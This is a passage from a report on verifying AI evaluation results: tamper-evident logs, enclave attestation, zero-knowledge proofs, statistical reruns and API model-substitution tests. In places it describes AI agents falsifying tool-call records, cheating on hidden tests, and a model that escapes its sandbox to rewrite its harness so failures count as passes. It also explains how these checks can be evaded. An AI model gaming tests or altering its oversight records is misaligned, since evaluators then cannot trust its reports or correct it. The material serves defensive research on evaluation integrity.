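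Bindschaedler and colleagues store their roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. They estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 actions, based on measured usage and assumed fees. They did not compare it in practice with a timestamping authority or an ordinary transparency log. According to their analysis, a blockchain is worth its cost mainly when the parties have not agreed on someone neutral to keep the roots. A developer and an outside evaluator can name such a keeper in the contract they sign before the test, so they will seldom need a blockchain.

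Zhang's system, PunkGo, is for people who run agents on their own computers. Every action passes through a small trusted program that checks permissions and writes the Merkle log. PunkGo handled about 400 actions per second, with a median delay below 1.3 milliseconds. Zhang reports that tests confirmed its protection against agents with ordinary permissions. But a person with full control of the computer can stop the program and rebuild the tree, and a way to compare roots with outsiders is planned but not built. PunkGo could therefore protect a log from the tested model but not from the developer whose machine it runs on.

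Alpay and Başaran apply their method to measurements of computer hardware, but it would also suit AI scores well. Every number in their paper carries the hash of a record of how they calculated it, and that record contains the hashes of the raw measurements. A reader with the archive can recalculate each median and average offline. In an AI safety report, the figure "53%" could carry the hash of a record that contains the formula "successes divided by attempts" and the hashes of the 400 scored transcripts. If someone changed only the figure in the report, a check against the record would fail.

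They also found a weakness in their own checks. Their software verifies a large calculation by testing it with random numbers. When these numbers were fixed in advance, an attacker who knew them could falsify half of the output and still pass. Deriving the numbers from the finished output closed this gap. For the same reason, evaluators should choose which transcripts to inspect only after the log's root is fixed. A witness should supply part of the randomness, because an evaluator that controlled all of it could keep changing an unimportant record until it got the selection it wanted.

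None of these projects tested a log during a real AI safety evaluation with a dishonest participant. Registering runs is a proposal here, and its effect on what developers publish is unknown.

### False entries at the source

A tamper-evident log preserves whatever is written to it, including falsehoods. The mailing-list post *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) cites Kelsey's warning that such logs help only if the machine "is honest when the logs are written." When OpenAI's agents falsified tool calls in July 2026, a hash chain would have preserved the false entries along with the true ones.

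The remedy is for the tool executor to sign each entry from outside the model's control. After every tool call, it would sign the run and entry numbers, the previous hash, the command it sent, the hash of the output it received, and the time. The signing key must never be in the sandbox. Keeping it in a separate small program that accepts entries only from the executor is safer still, because a flaw in the executor's code would then not expose the key. An agent that had taken over the executor could still request signatures on false entries, but with changing keys it could not replace earlier entries.

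In this arrangement, an agent cannot run one command and have the record show another unless it breaks into the executor. It also cannot hide activity by resetting its environment. The executor keeps counting after a reset, so the earlier entries remain, and the reset should appear as its own entry.

The signature shows only that the executor received this output. The output may still be false, so readers should compare it with observations from outside the sandbox. For example, if a transcript shows an agent capturing a flag by breaking into the target machine, but a network monitor with its own key recorded no traffic to that machine, the agent must have obtained the flag in some other way.

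Some actions may never reach the executor. An agent can use one tool call to start a program that keeps running for hours, and the log will contain only the command that started it. An operator could also switch the recorder off for part of a run. Bindschaedler and colleagues say they do not promise that every action reaches their log. They suggest running the program that handles tool calls on attested hardware, so that outsiders could check that it was the published version with recording built in, but they have not built this.

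## Proving that a given model and test produced a score

A witnessed log can show that nobody has changed an entry recording a 53% score for the release candidate, but not that the release candidate produced that score. An outside evaluator who runs the test over a remote connection has the same problem, because the developer could have connected them to a different model. Evaluators need evidence that links a score to the exact weights and test that produced it, and developers want to provide that evidence without handing over the weights.

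Such evidence can come from attested hardware, a processor that isolates a computation and signs a statement of which software it loaded. The alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation gave a certain result but does not reveal its secret inputs. By 2026, attested hardware could run large models at close to normal speed, while zero-knowledge proofs still required too much computation to be practical for models of that size.

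### How an enclave identifies its software

The isolated computation runs in an enclave, in effect a small closed computer inside a larger one. The larger machine's operator, usually a cloud company, can start and stop the enclave but should not be able to look inside. Early versions such as Intel's SGX isolated a single program and had little memory. Newer ones, including Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, can isolate a whole virtual machine with enough memory to run a language model.

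*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how the protection works on Intel and AMD chips. When an enclave starts, the chip generates a new key and encrypts the enclave's memory with it. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. A cloud administrator who copied the memory would get only encrypted data.

Encryption keeps administrators out, but the evaluator also needs to know what is running inside. Each layer of software therefore hashes the next one before starting it. For example, the firmware hashes the operating system, and the operating system hashes the test program. The results form a running measurement, much like the hash chain in a log:

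`m_i = H(m_(i-1) || H(layer_i))`

If anyone changes a layer before it loads, the final measurement is different.

The chip then signs a report that contains the measurement. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into every chip, the chip derives its signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Software in the enclave can add its own data to the report, such as the hash of a model.

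*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for anyone who receives such a report. The signature must lead back to the manufacturer's certificate, the measurement must match the approved software, and the report must include a random number that the recipient has just sent. The random number proves that the report is new. Without it, an operator could load different software and present a genuine report from before the change.

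The enclave also creates a key pair when it starts and puts the public key in the report. The evaluator uses this key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. Without this connection, the operator could show the evaluator a report from a genuine enclave but send the test questions to another machine.

A measurement is only a hash, so it means little until the evaluator knows which software produces it. An operator could publish harmless source code and load a program built from something else. Rebuilding the program from the published code may not show whether this happened, because build tools often add details such as the time, which can give two builds of the same code different hashes. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who starts from the same source gets an identical file. Trask and colleagues point out that a single honest person can expose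 a substitution by rebuilding the software and publishing the mismatch.

Reproducible builds cannot cover the lowest layers because chip makers keep their microcode and security firmware secret, so users have to trust the manufacturer for that code. But the code is the same for every customer, so a cloud operator cannot alter it to target one evaluator. An evaluator can also reject reports from chips with outdated firmware.

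### Attestable Audits step by step

Schnabl and colleagues designed Attestable Audits for a developer that will not share its weights, an auditor that shares its test only with a regulator, and a host that neither of them trusts. The auditor and the regulator first agree on the test's code and data. The procedure then has four steps:

1. **Preparing the model.** An enclave may be too small for the full model, so the developer can have it compressed by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The enclave starts and publishes a report with its public key. The developer checks the report and uploads the encrypted model. The enclave decrypts and compresses it, hashes both versions, and signs a statement linking the two hashes. It then returns the compressed model to the developer in encrypted form.
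2. **Running the audit.** A new enclave starts and publishes its own report. The developer uploads the encrypted compressed model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test. The enclave runs both in a sandbox, because malicious code from either party could otherwise interfere with the program that does the hashing and signing.
3. **Publishing the result.** The enclave signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to a single overall score. The score and statement go into a transparency log, and the enclave shuts down.
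4. **Answering a user.** Another enclave downloads the earlier statements, and the developer loads the model. The enclave stops if the model's hash does not match the audited one. Otherwise, the user sends an encrypted prompt and receives the reply with a signed statement that covers the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the audit score.

A user who receives a harmful reply can use the statement from the last step to show a regulator that a model with that audit score produced the reply. Each session gets a new enclave with empty memory, so one user's prompts cannot reach the next user.

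The main text describes a signed statement that includes the score, but in step 3 of the published pseudocode the enclave signs only the hashes of the model and the test and publishes the score separately. If a programmer followed the pseudocode, someone could put a score of 49.75% next to a genuine statement from a test that gave 53%. The omission is probably a mistake, because the pseudocode also uses the wrong input to recover the auditor's key. Adding a hash of the score to the signed data would fix it. Bicakci's design, which covers language models that help score grant applications, includes the evaluation output in the signed record.

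The enclave also releases only the overall score. This keeps the test questions secret, but it also prevents anyone from checking the transcripts for refusals, which Dubois and colleagues were able to do in the Cybench run. An enclave could encrypt the transcripts for the auditor and include their hash in the signed statement. The auditor could then investigate a suspicious score without revealing the questions to the developer or the host.

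### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and used it to run Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, compressed to 4 bits per weight. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of which try to provoke harmful replies). For comparison, they also ran the compressed model on ordinary processors without an enclave, and ran a 16-bit version on a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally runs language models.

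| Setup | Cost per hour | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU accuracy | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $0.38 | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $0.19 | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $0.38 | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| No enclave, GPU | $0.89 | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The paper's introduction gives the cost of an attestable audit as 21.7 times that of GPU inference. According to the table, this figure compares ordinary processor cores without an enclave ($2.61) with the GPU ($0.12). The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

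Isolation caused little of this difference. The enclave was only 10% slower than the same four cores running without an enclave. It cost about twice as much per token, mainly because it needed a larger rented machine, with half of the cores left outside the enclave. The rest of the difference came from running a language model without a GPU, because Nitro Enclaves did not support GPUs.

These costs would rule out most agent tests. In the Cybench run, each attempt had a budget of 2.5 million tokens. An attempt that used all of it would cost $145 in the prototype's enclave and $3 on the GPU. At 1.84 tokens per second, that many tokens would take almost 16 days, although a real attempt would take less time because models read text faster than they write it. Serving users this way would be just as impractical, since a 200-token reply would take nearly two minutes.

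The compressed model also scored 7.5 percentage points lower in the enclave than the 16-bit version did on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the lower precision and a difference in how much text the model could process at once. They suggest that a developer could deploy the full model and use the statement from step 1 to convince others that the audit of the compressed model is a valid approximation. But that statement proves only that the compressed model came from the full one, not that the two behave alike. Suppose the full model in the Cybench example scores 53% and the compressed one 49%. The developer could then release the full model without safeguards on the basis of a genuine, attested score.

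The same compressed model's MMLU score also varied from 48.6% to 52.6% across the three setups without a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute this variation to randomness in how the model picks words. A developer could therefore run an attested audit several times and publish only the result it likes. Every signature would still be valid, so developers need to register each attested audit before running it, as they do with ordinary tests.

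### Larger models and verifiable clean rooms

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports a test on eight GPUs with GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters. Enclave protection made ordinary use of the model 6.7% slower. Two earlier statements by Schnabl and colleagues are therefore out of date. They expected a version with GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, and noted in 2025 that enclaves could not yet span several GPUs.

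The test was part of a project by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, to build what McCann-Sayles and Verma call a verifiable clean room. The developer supplies the weights, the auditor supplies the test, and both receive proof of what ran. The auditor leaves with only the results that both sides agreed to release. Unlike Attestable Audits, Pour Demain's setup also gives the auditor limited access to the model's internal workings. The auditor can record the model's internal activity, shift it in a chosen direction, or see which parts of the network handle each token.

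This deeper access made the enclave more expensive. With UK AISI's tool vllm-lens attached, GLM-5.1 ran 33.4% slower inside the enclave than outside it. Measurements on another model help explain the increase:

| How the model ran | Outside the enclave | Inside the enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Without recorded instructions | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
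| Without recorded instructions, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

A GPU normally gets its instructions for each token as one recorded sequence. Vllm-lens must interrupt that sequence to copy out internal activity, so the main processor sends the instructions individually. In an enclave, the hardware encrypts all this traffic, and the delays from hundreds of small messages per token accumulate, although the GPU's own calculations run at nearly full speed.

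The percentages exclude the larger slowdown caused by turning off the recorded instructions, which made the model more than three times slower even outside the enclave. A protected test with vllm-lens took almost five times as long as normal use outside an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a redesigned tool could avoid part of this slowdown by interrupting only the layers under study.

Both work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave platform that Pour Demain used, so they have an interest in showing that the method is practical. But even a fivefold slowdown is acceptable for a short investigation, so speed is no longer a strong reason for a developer to refuse white-box tests, at least for models that fit on eight GPUs.

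### The double-blind pilot with Gemini

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. In a double-blind evaluation, the evaluator cannot see the weights and the developer cannot see the questions. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), the main purpose was to prevent contamination, a threat to the test's validity. The hardware used in the pilot can also provide evidence of which model and test produced a result.

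In an earlier trial in 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, worked with Anthropic and UK AISI to test GPT-2, an old open model, on five rows of a biology dataset. The trial showed that the software worked, but it used only public material, so neither organization had to trust the software with anything secret.

The 2026 pilot used real secrets, including the private weights of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. These prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran another test with its own prompts on harmful content in Singapore's context.

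For the AILuminate test, the enclave ran on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU in Google's cloud. OpenMined's software PySyft managed the exchange. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the test and prepare their files.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives that party the power to switch it off, but no other privilege.
3. Both request the signed report and check it.
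4. If their programs need to work closely together, they exchange mock versions to write code against.
5. Each uploads its code and secret files.
6. Each reviews and approves the other's code. A party can black out sections that contain trade secrets, but the enclave must confirm that those sections call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
7. The enclave runs the test after both have approved it, and sends the results to whichever party they agreed on.

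The pilot did not meet all the requirements of this design, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge:

| Requirement | Pilot |
|---|---|
| The evaluator can inspect the developer's code or confirm that hidden sections call only approved functions | Neither was possible for some of Google's proprietary code |
| Outsiders can rebuild the software and get the same hashes | The operating system's source is public, but each build requires private signing keys, so outsiders cannot reproduce it |
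| Participants can verify the report without relying on one another | Google's services signed and verified it |

AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the setup. In principle, that code could have copied the prompts out of the enclave or used a safer model to answer them. A matching hash would not have ruled out either possibility, because nobody outside Google could check what the code did.

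Google's several roles also weaken the usual argument for enclaves, which is that a cloud company and a chip manufacturer would have to collude to deceive the user. Google was both the cloud company and the developer under test, and it helped verify the report. The pilot therefore seems to protect well against prompts accidentally leaking into training data, but much less well against deliberate deception by Google.

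The pilot also did not attest a score. AVERI decrypted the model's responses and its staff graded them, so the enclave could at most provide evidence of where the responses came from. Trask and colleagues also do not describe a published hash of the weights or a check that Google's public service runs the same ones. Step 4 of Attestable Audits would have linked the tested weights to the public service.

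Trask and colleagues publish no scores from either test. Neither do Isaac and colleagues in their announcement, nor OpenMined in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, though OpenMined refers readers to posts by AVERI and MLCommons for more detail. The technical report also omits the number of prompts. It identifies the prompts as version 1.0 of the benchmark but mentions the hazard criteria of version 1.4, so it is unclear which criteria AVERI applied. The pilot is evidence that organizations will put real secrets into a shared enclave, but it has not yet given the public a result to check.

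The participants found legal agreements and code review a greater obstacle than computing overhead. Their figure for that overhead, less than 5%, comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not from a measurement in the pilot. The largest models would need many machines working together, which Trask and colleagues leave for future work.

### Whether attestation can catch a model that changes its harness

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make tests of very capable models safer. They write that if a model tried to change its harness, weights or sandbox, the hash would no longer match and "the instance would immediately come to a halt," but this does not follow from the mechanism they describe.

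The enclave measures software as it loads, so the measurement does not reflect later changes in memory. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that allows remote logins, where an administrator could change the code after an outsider has received the signed hash. A model that broke out of its sandbox could likewise change the running harness to count failures as passes. A new report would still contain the approved measurement, and the enclave would sign the false score together with the correct hashes of the model and the test.

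A signed report also would not stop the machine. Another program would have to request new reports, detect a mismatch and shut the enclave down.

The operating system can also add to the measurement each time it loads another program, or compare each block it reads from a read-only disk with a stored hash. These checks would reveal a changed harness file when the system next loaded it, but not a change made only in memory.

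The weights need a separate check because they enter the enclave after it has started. In the Attestable Audits listing, the enclave hashes the model only after the test. Hashing it before and after would show whether the enclave's copy had changed during the run, as long as the model could not access the hashing program.

The enclave keeps the host out, but the sandbox still has to keep the tested model away from the harness and the scorer, as in any other test. An evaluator could also put the scorer in a second enclave with its own signed report, so that an agent that took over the harness could not rewrite the grading code.

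Even then, if an agent made a command return false output, an attested harness would record that output unchanged. Neither the Attestable Audits prototype nor the Gemini pilot tested an agent with tools, so neither shows how enclaves perform in such cases.

### Hardware attacks and trust in the manufacturer

Researchers have repeatedly broken the isolation that enclaves depend on. Schnabl and colleagues cite three attacks. CipherLeaks (2021) extracted secrets from AMD's enclaves by observing how the encrypted memory changed. Heckler (2024) used malicious interrupts, which are signals a host sends to make a processor stop and handle something else. BadRAM (2025) made two addresses lead to the same physical memory, a technique called memory aliasing, so an attacker could reach protected data through a seemingly unrelated address.

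An attacker who can read the enclave's memory can steal the weights or the test questions, but the score may still be correct. Write access lets an attacker change the score before the enclave signs it. A stolen signing key is the most serious case for evaluation records, because the thief could produce a valid report for a test that never ran.

Physical access to the machine makes an enclave easier to attack. A developer that hosts an enclave in its own data center can open the server, attach equipment and try attacks for months without anyone noticing. The enclave should therefore be in a data center that the developer does not control if outsiders are supposed to trust the score.

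Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware, and evaluators can then reject reports from older versions, but they must still decide what to do with scores from before the fix. If a signing key leaks, entries recorded in a witnessed log before the leak cannot have been forged with that key. However, someone may have known of an attack before it was published, so evaluators should rerun important tests on updated hardware.

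Even without a flaw, users must trust the manufacturer to protect its certification keys and to build the chips as described. With Nitro Enclaves, Amazon is both the cloud provider and the hardware vendor, so it could break the guarantee alone. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several vendors. An attacker would then have to compromise all of them to forge matching scores. But every enclave would hold the weights and the questions, so an attacker would need to break only one to steal them. Using several vendors is therefore risky for a closed model with secret questions, but a good choice when the model is open and the test is public.

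### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip or its manufacturer. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zk-SNARKs* (South and colleagues, 2024), cited by Schnabl and colleagues, is an early design for applying these proofs to evaluations. A zk-SNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check, even when the original computation was long.

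The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights:

`C = H(salt || weights)`

After the test, the developer publishes a score and a proof of this statement: "I know a salt and a set of weights that match C, and a model with these weights, given these questions and this scoring rule, gets this score." Anyone can check the proof against C, the questions, the rule and the score, but learns nothing about the weights beyond what the statement reveals. If the developer used a weaker model or changed 13 answers, it could not produce a valid proof.

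The developer must publish C before it sees the questions, or it could train a model on them and commit to that one. The party that makes the proof needs both the weights and the questions, so an evaluator that uses this method with a closed model has to show the developer the questions and cannot safely reuse them to test the developer's next model. An enclave avoids this because it can keep the weights secret from the evaluator and the questions secret from the developer.

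Proving a score takes a lot of computing because the model's calculation is so large. Software translates that calculation into a huge set of equations and does cryptographic work for each part. A model with 8 billion weights performs roughly 8 billion multiplications for every token, so just reading 500 prompts of 100 tokens each takes about 400 trillion. Proof systems also work with whole numbers, while language models use fractions and functions such as exponentials, which require many extra equations. Developers often round the numbers to reduce the work, and the proof then applies to a rounded model that may behave slightly differently from the one in use.

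In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues described this approach as orders of magnitude slower than theirs. In April 2026, Bicakci called proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters and described them as an option for the medium to long term. The amount of computation depends on the model's design, the length of the text and how the system represents numbers. The GPU in the Attestable Audits comparison would process those 50,000 tokens in about four minutes. If proving took a thousand times as long, the test would need almost three days, and if it took a million times as long, nearly eight years.

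Proving only some of the answers would take less work, but not much less when a few answers decide the result. Suppose the developer commits to all 400 answers in a test, and a witness then picks some at random for the developer to prove. If the developer has falsified 13 of them, a sample of 20 has only about an even chance of including one. A sample of 100 would catch the developer about 98% of the time and take a quarter of the work of proving all 400.

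Other cryptographic methods let computers calculate with encrypted data, which could also hide the questions from the developer. Bicakci considers the main one, fully homomorphic encryption, impractical for language models by several orders of magnitude.

For now, zero-knowledge proofs suit small models, such as a classifier that screens prompts for dangerous requests. Tests of agents would remain difficult to prove even if the proofs needed much less computation. When an agent runs a command, the output comes from another computer, and a proof about the model would have to take that output as given. Proving the whole test would also require translating the sandbox's operating system and every program in it into equations. Otherwise, the proof would still depend on a harness outside the agent's control to record what each command returned.

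## Repeating a test from outside

Most published scores come with neither an attested report nor a zero-knowledge proof. An outsider can still check such a score by repeating some or all of the work behind it. Repeating more of the test lets them find more kinds of alteration but requires more access.

### Four ways to check a score

The easiest check is to recompute the total from the individual results, which exposes missing items as well as an edited or miscalculated summary. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified on its models o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems. A model that solved 334 of those problems would score 70% on the 477 but 66.8% on all 500.

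An evaluator who also has the stored transcripts and the answer keys can rescore the test with a trusted copy of the scorer, which reveals changes to individual scores. A scorer that compares two flags always returns the same result for the same pair, so if someone had turned 13 passes into fails in the Cybench example, the evaluator could identify all 13.

Rescoring cannot show whether the transcripts are genuine or whether the developer picked the run it liked best. To check either, the evaluator has to rerun the same tasks on the same model, which requires the model, the harness and the original settings.

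The most demanding check is a new test of the same ability, with tasks the developer has never seen. It can reveal that a high score depended on knowing the questions. OpenAI recommends private or newly written tasks where possible. Experts have to write the tasks, and the evaluator must keep them secret from whoever hosts the model. For open models, METR therefore looks for a hosting company that serves the model correctly and keeps none of the data.

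| Check | Access needed | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing the total | Item scores | An edited total, missing items | Changed item scores |
| Rescoring transcripts | Transcripts, answer keys, scorer | Changed item scores, an altered scorer | False or selected transcripts |
| Rerunning the test | Model, tasks, harness, settings | Invented transcripts, an unusually lucky run, another model's score | Small changes, training on the tasks |
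| New private test | Model, new tasks | A score that depended on known questions | Small changes, changes that a difference in difficulty could explain |

The later checks cover more kinds of alteration but are worse at finding small ones. In the Cybench example, changing 13 passes lowers the score by 3.25 percentage points. A new run of 400 attempts has a random error of about 2.5 points, and the difference between two such runs has an error of about 3.5 points. A rerun would therefore usually miss a change that rescoring would certainly find. An evaluator who has the transcripts should rescore them before paying for a new run.

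A rerun also repeats the original test's faults. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes IQuest-Coder, a programming model that beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. The test environment apparently contained each project's full version history, including later fixes, and the model copied solutions from it. A second run in the same environment would probably have produced the same high score.

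A new test avoids such faults but is rarely exactly as hard as the old one. The evaluator can measure the difference in difficulty by giving both tests to several other models. If four models score about 10 points lower on the new test and a fifth scores 30 points lower, the fifth model's original result needs an explanation.

### Why honest repeats differ

Two honest evaluators can get different scores for the same model. Epoch AI examined why, partly using GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Four widely used programs for running this test word the instructions differently. They also differ in their default temperature (0, 0.5 or 1), the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words.

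When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The test had too few questions for these differences to be statistically significant, and Epoch saw a similar spread even when it kept the same setup. A developer could therefore report 80% and an outsider 74% with both reporting their results honestly.

The harness matters more in tests of agents because it determines which tools and instructions the model gets. On SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The harness also affects how much of a long task the model can keep track of. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated network attacks when the harness condensed earlier parts of the interaction to preserve the relevant information.

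With open models, the choice of hosting company can matter even more. In Epoch's GPQA-Diamond test, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% at some hosts and below 40% at others, according to The Decoder. Some hosts rejected requests because too many had arrived at once. Others returned empty answers or cut answers off before the advertised limit. Amazon's service did not receive the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels.

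These gaps exaggerate how much the models themselves differed, because Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers, which it doesn't normally do for the scores it publishes. But an inexperienced evaluator might do the same unknowingly and then accuse the developer of inflating its score. Hosts also served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established models, so the risk is greatest just after a release, when outsiders most want to check the developer's claims. Logging every failed or shortened answer would reveal the problem, as would testing an older model with a well-established score through the same host.

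Scores can also depend on how the tester connects to the model. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on the customer-service test tau-bench.

Despite this variation, outside tests have often produced scores close to those developers reported. Epoch AI separately compared the GPQA-Diamond scores reported for eight leading models with its own results and found no significant difference for any of them. On average, the reported scores were only 0.7 points higher. The largest gap in a developer's favor was for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, with 69.8% reported and 67.0% measured.

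This is good evidence against large exaggerations on this benchmark, but not against small ones. Epoch's standard errors were between 2.0 and 3.2 points, so its test would have flagged only gaps of about 4 to 6 points or more. The test also allowed for random error in only one of the two scores. Allowing for error in both would have raised the gap needed to flag a score.

### A worked comparison on 198 questions

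Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 166 of 198 questions correctly (83.8%). An outside evaluator reruns the test and gets 154 (77.8%). If the evaluator knows only the two totals, they have to treat the runs as independent samples:

`p = (166 + 154) / (198 + 198) = 0.808`

`standard error = sqrt(p × (1 − p) × (1/198 + 1/198)) = 0.040`

`z = (0.838 − 0.778) / 0.040 ≈ 1.5`

Here, p is the share of correct answers in the two runs combined, and z is the gap measured in standard errors. If the runs differed only by chance, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in eight. Researchers usually call a result significant when that probability is below one in 20, which requires a z of about 2, so this difference is not significant.

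With the result for each question, the evaluator can compare the same questions across both runs:

| | Correct in outside run | Wrong in outside run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct in developer's run** | 146 | 20 | 166 |
| **Wrong in developer's run** | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| **Total** | 154 | 44 | 198 |

The runs agree on 170 questions, so only the other 28 provide evidence of a difference. If both runs had taken place under the same conditions, each of these 28 questions would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Instead, the model lost 20 correct answers and gained 8:

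`z = (20 − 8) / sqrt(20 + 8) ≈ 2.3`

This calculation is called McNemar's test. The exact coin-toss probability of a split at least this uneven is 3.6%, so the difference is now significant. The first calculation treated the runs as if each had used a different set of questions, so it included uncertainty about whether one set was harder. Both runs used the same questions, so the paired calculation can leave that uncertainty out. Outsiders can therefore check a developer's score much more precisely if the developer publishes its result for each question rather than only a percentage.

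A significant gap suggests that the two runs took place under different conditions. It is not evidence that anyone altered the record, because a different temperature, prompt or answer limit could also cause a gap. An evaluator who checked 20 honest developers at this threshold would expect about one significant gap by chance.

The 20 lost questions are the best place to look for the cause. If many of the evaluator's answers stop mid-sentence, the host probably cut them off. If the developer's transcript shows answer B marked correct when the answer key has C, the scorer made an error or someone changed the score. Without transcripts to compare, the evaluator can repeat the test several times with the developer's exact settings. Evaluators usually run GPQA-Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the results, which reduces the part of the gap due to chance.

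### When the record is intact but the score is wrong

Even a successful repetition can confirm a misleading score. Human reviewers cut METR's time horizon for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to about 6 by changing which successes counted in the same transcripts.

METR gives an agent six independent runs at each task, for a total of about 1,000 runs. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the agent may have cheated, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. The evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

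An outsider who recomputed GPT-5.4's initial result, or ran the automatic scorer on the same transcripts, would have gotten the higher figure again. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on those decisions.

The result can depend on them heavily. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same harness. In some tasks, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about hidden tests. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports three estimates based on the same runs:

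| Treatment of flagged attempts | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The 95% confidence interval for the first estimate runs from 5 to 40 hours, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If another evaluator published 71 hours for this model, the difference from METR's 11.3 hours would come from the scoring rule, not from an altered record. Recording the automatic score with the reviewer's decision and reason would let outsiders calculate the result under either rule.

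### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

A score can also be genuine but belong to a different model from the one people can use. When Meta released the open model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, a different version of it ranked second on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The programmer and blogger Simon Willison reported the ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then added a correction because he had missed that Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version".

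In a response that Willison (2025) quoted on April 8, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review, promised to add the released version to the ranking, and changed its rules for developers. By April 12, the released version ranked 32nd (The Decoder, 2025), behind older models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model*.

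The two versions clearly performed differently, but the gap may have been smaller than a fall of 30 places suggests, since The Decoder also noted that the scores of neighboring models often differed only slightly.

This happened without anyone altering a record. The model's identifier on LMArena even included the word "Experimental". Recounting the votes would have confirmed second place, because people had preferred that version's answers. Ranking the released model on the same website showed how much the customization had mattered. LMArena could do this, and be sure which model it was adding, because Meta had published the weights.

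Epoch found no significant difference between its own GPQA-Diamond score for Maverick and the one Meta reported. But confirming one of a developer's scores is weak evidence about the others, because they may come from a different version of the model.

### Testing which model an API serves

Outsiders usually reach a model through an API, an interface that lets programs send it requests. They can check for a substituted model by using statistical tests to compare the API's answers with those of a reference model.

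Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same 25 prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model. They collect an average of 10 answers per prompt from each. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test then compares three averages:

`distance = similarity within API answers + similarity within reference answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups`

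If both groups come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. To find out how large it could get by chance, the researchers repeatedly draw two groups from the reference model and calculate the distance between them. They set the threshold so that an honest API has a 5% chance of failing.

In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as storing the weights with fewer bits or adding a hidden watermark to the text. It detected every swap that replaced one model with another, except for some within the Llama family, where the rate could fall to about 75%.

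The team also checked 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them failed. If all 31 had offered faithful copies, the test should have produced only one or two false alarms. The result is strong evidence that some services' models differed from Meta's published weights, but not that any provider intended to deceive its customers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that merely running a model on different software can lead to false test results.

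That paper also identified an easy way to evade the test. When the provider used a substitute for only 20% of the requests, chosen at random, the test did no better than chance. *API-TAIL*, a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to detect such partial substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test with three steps:

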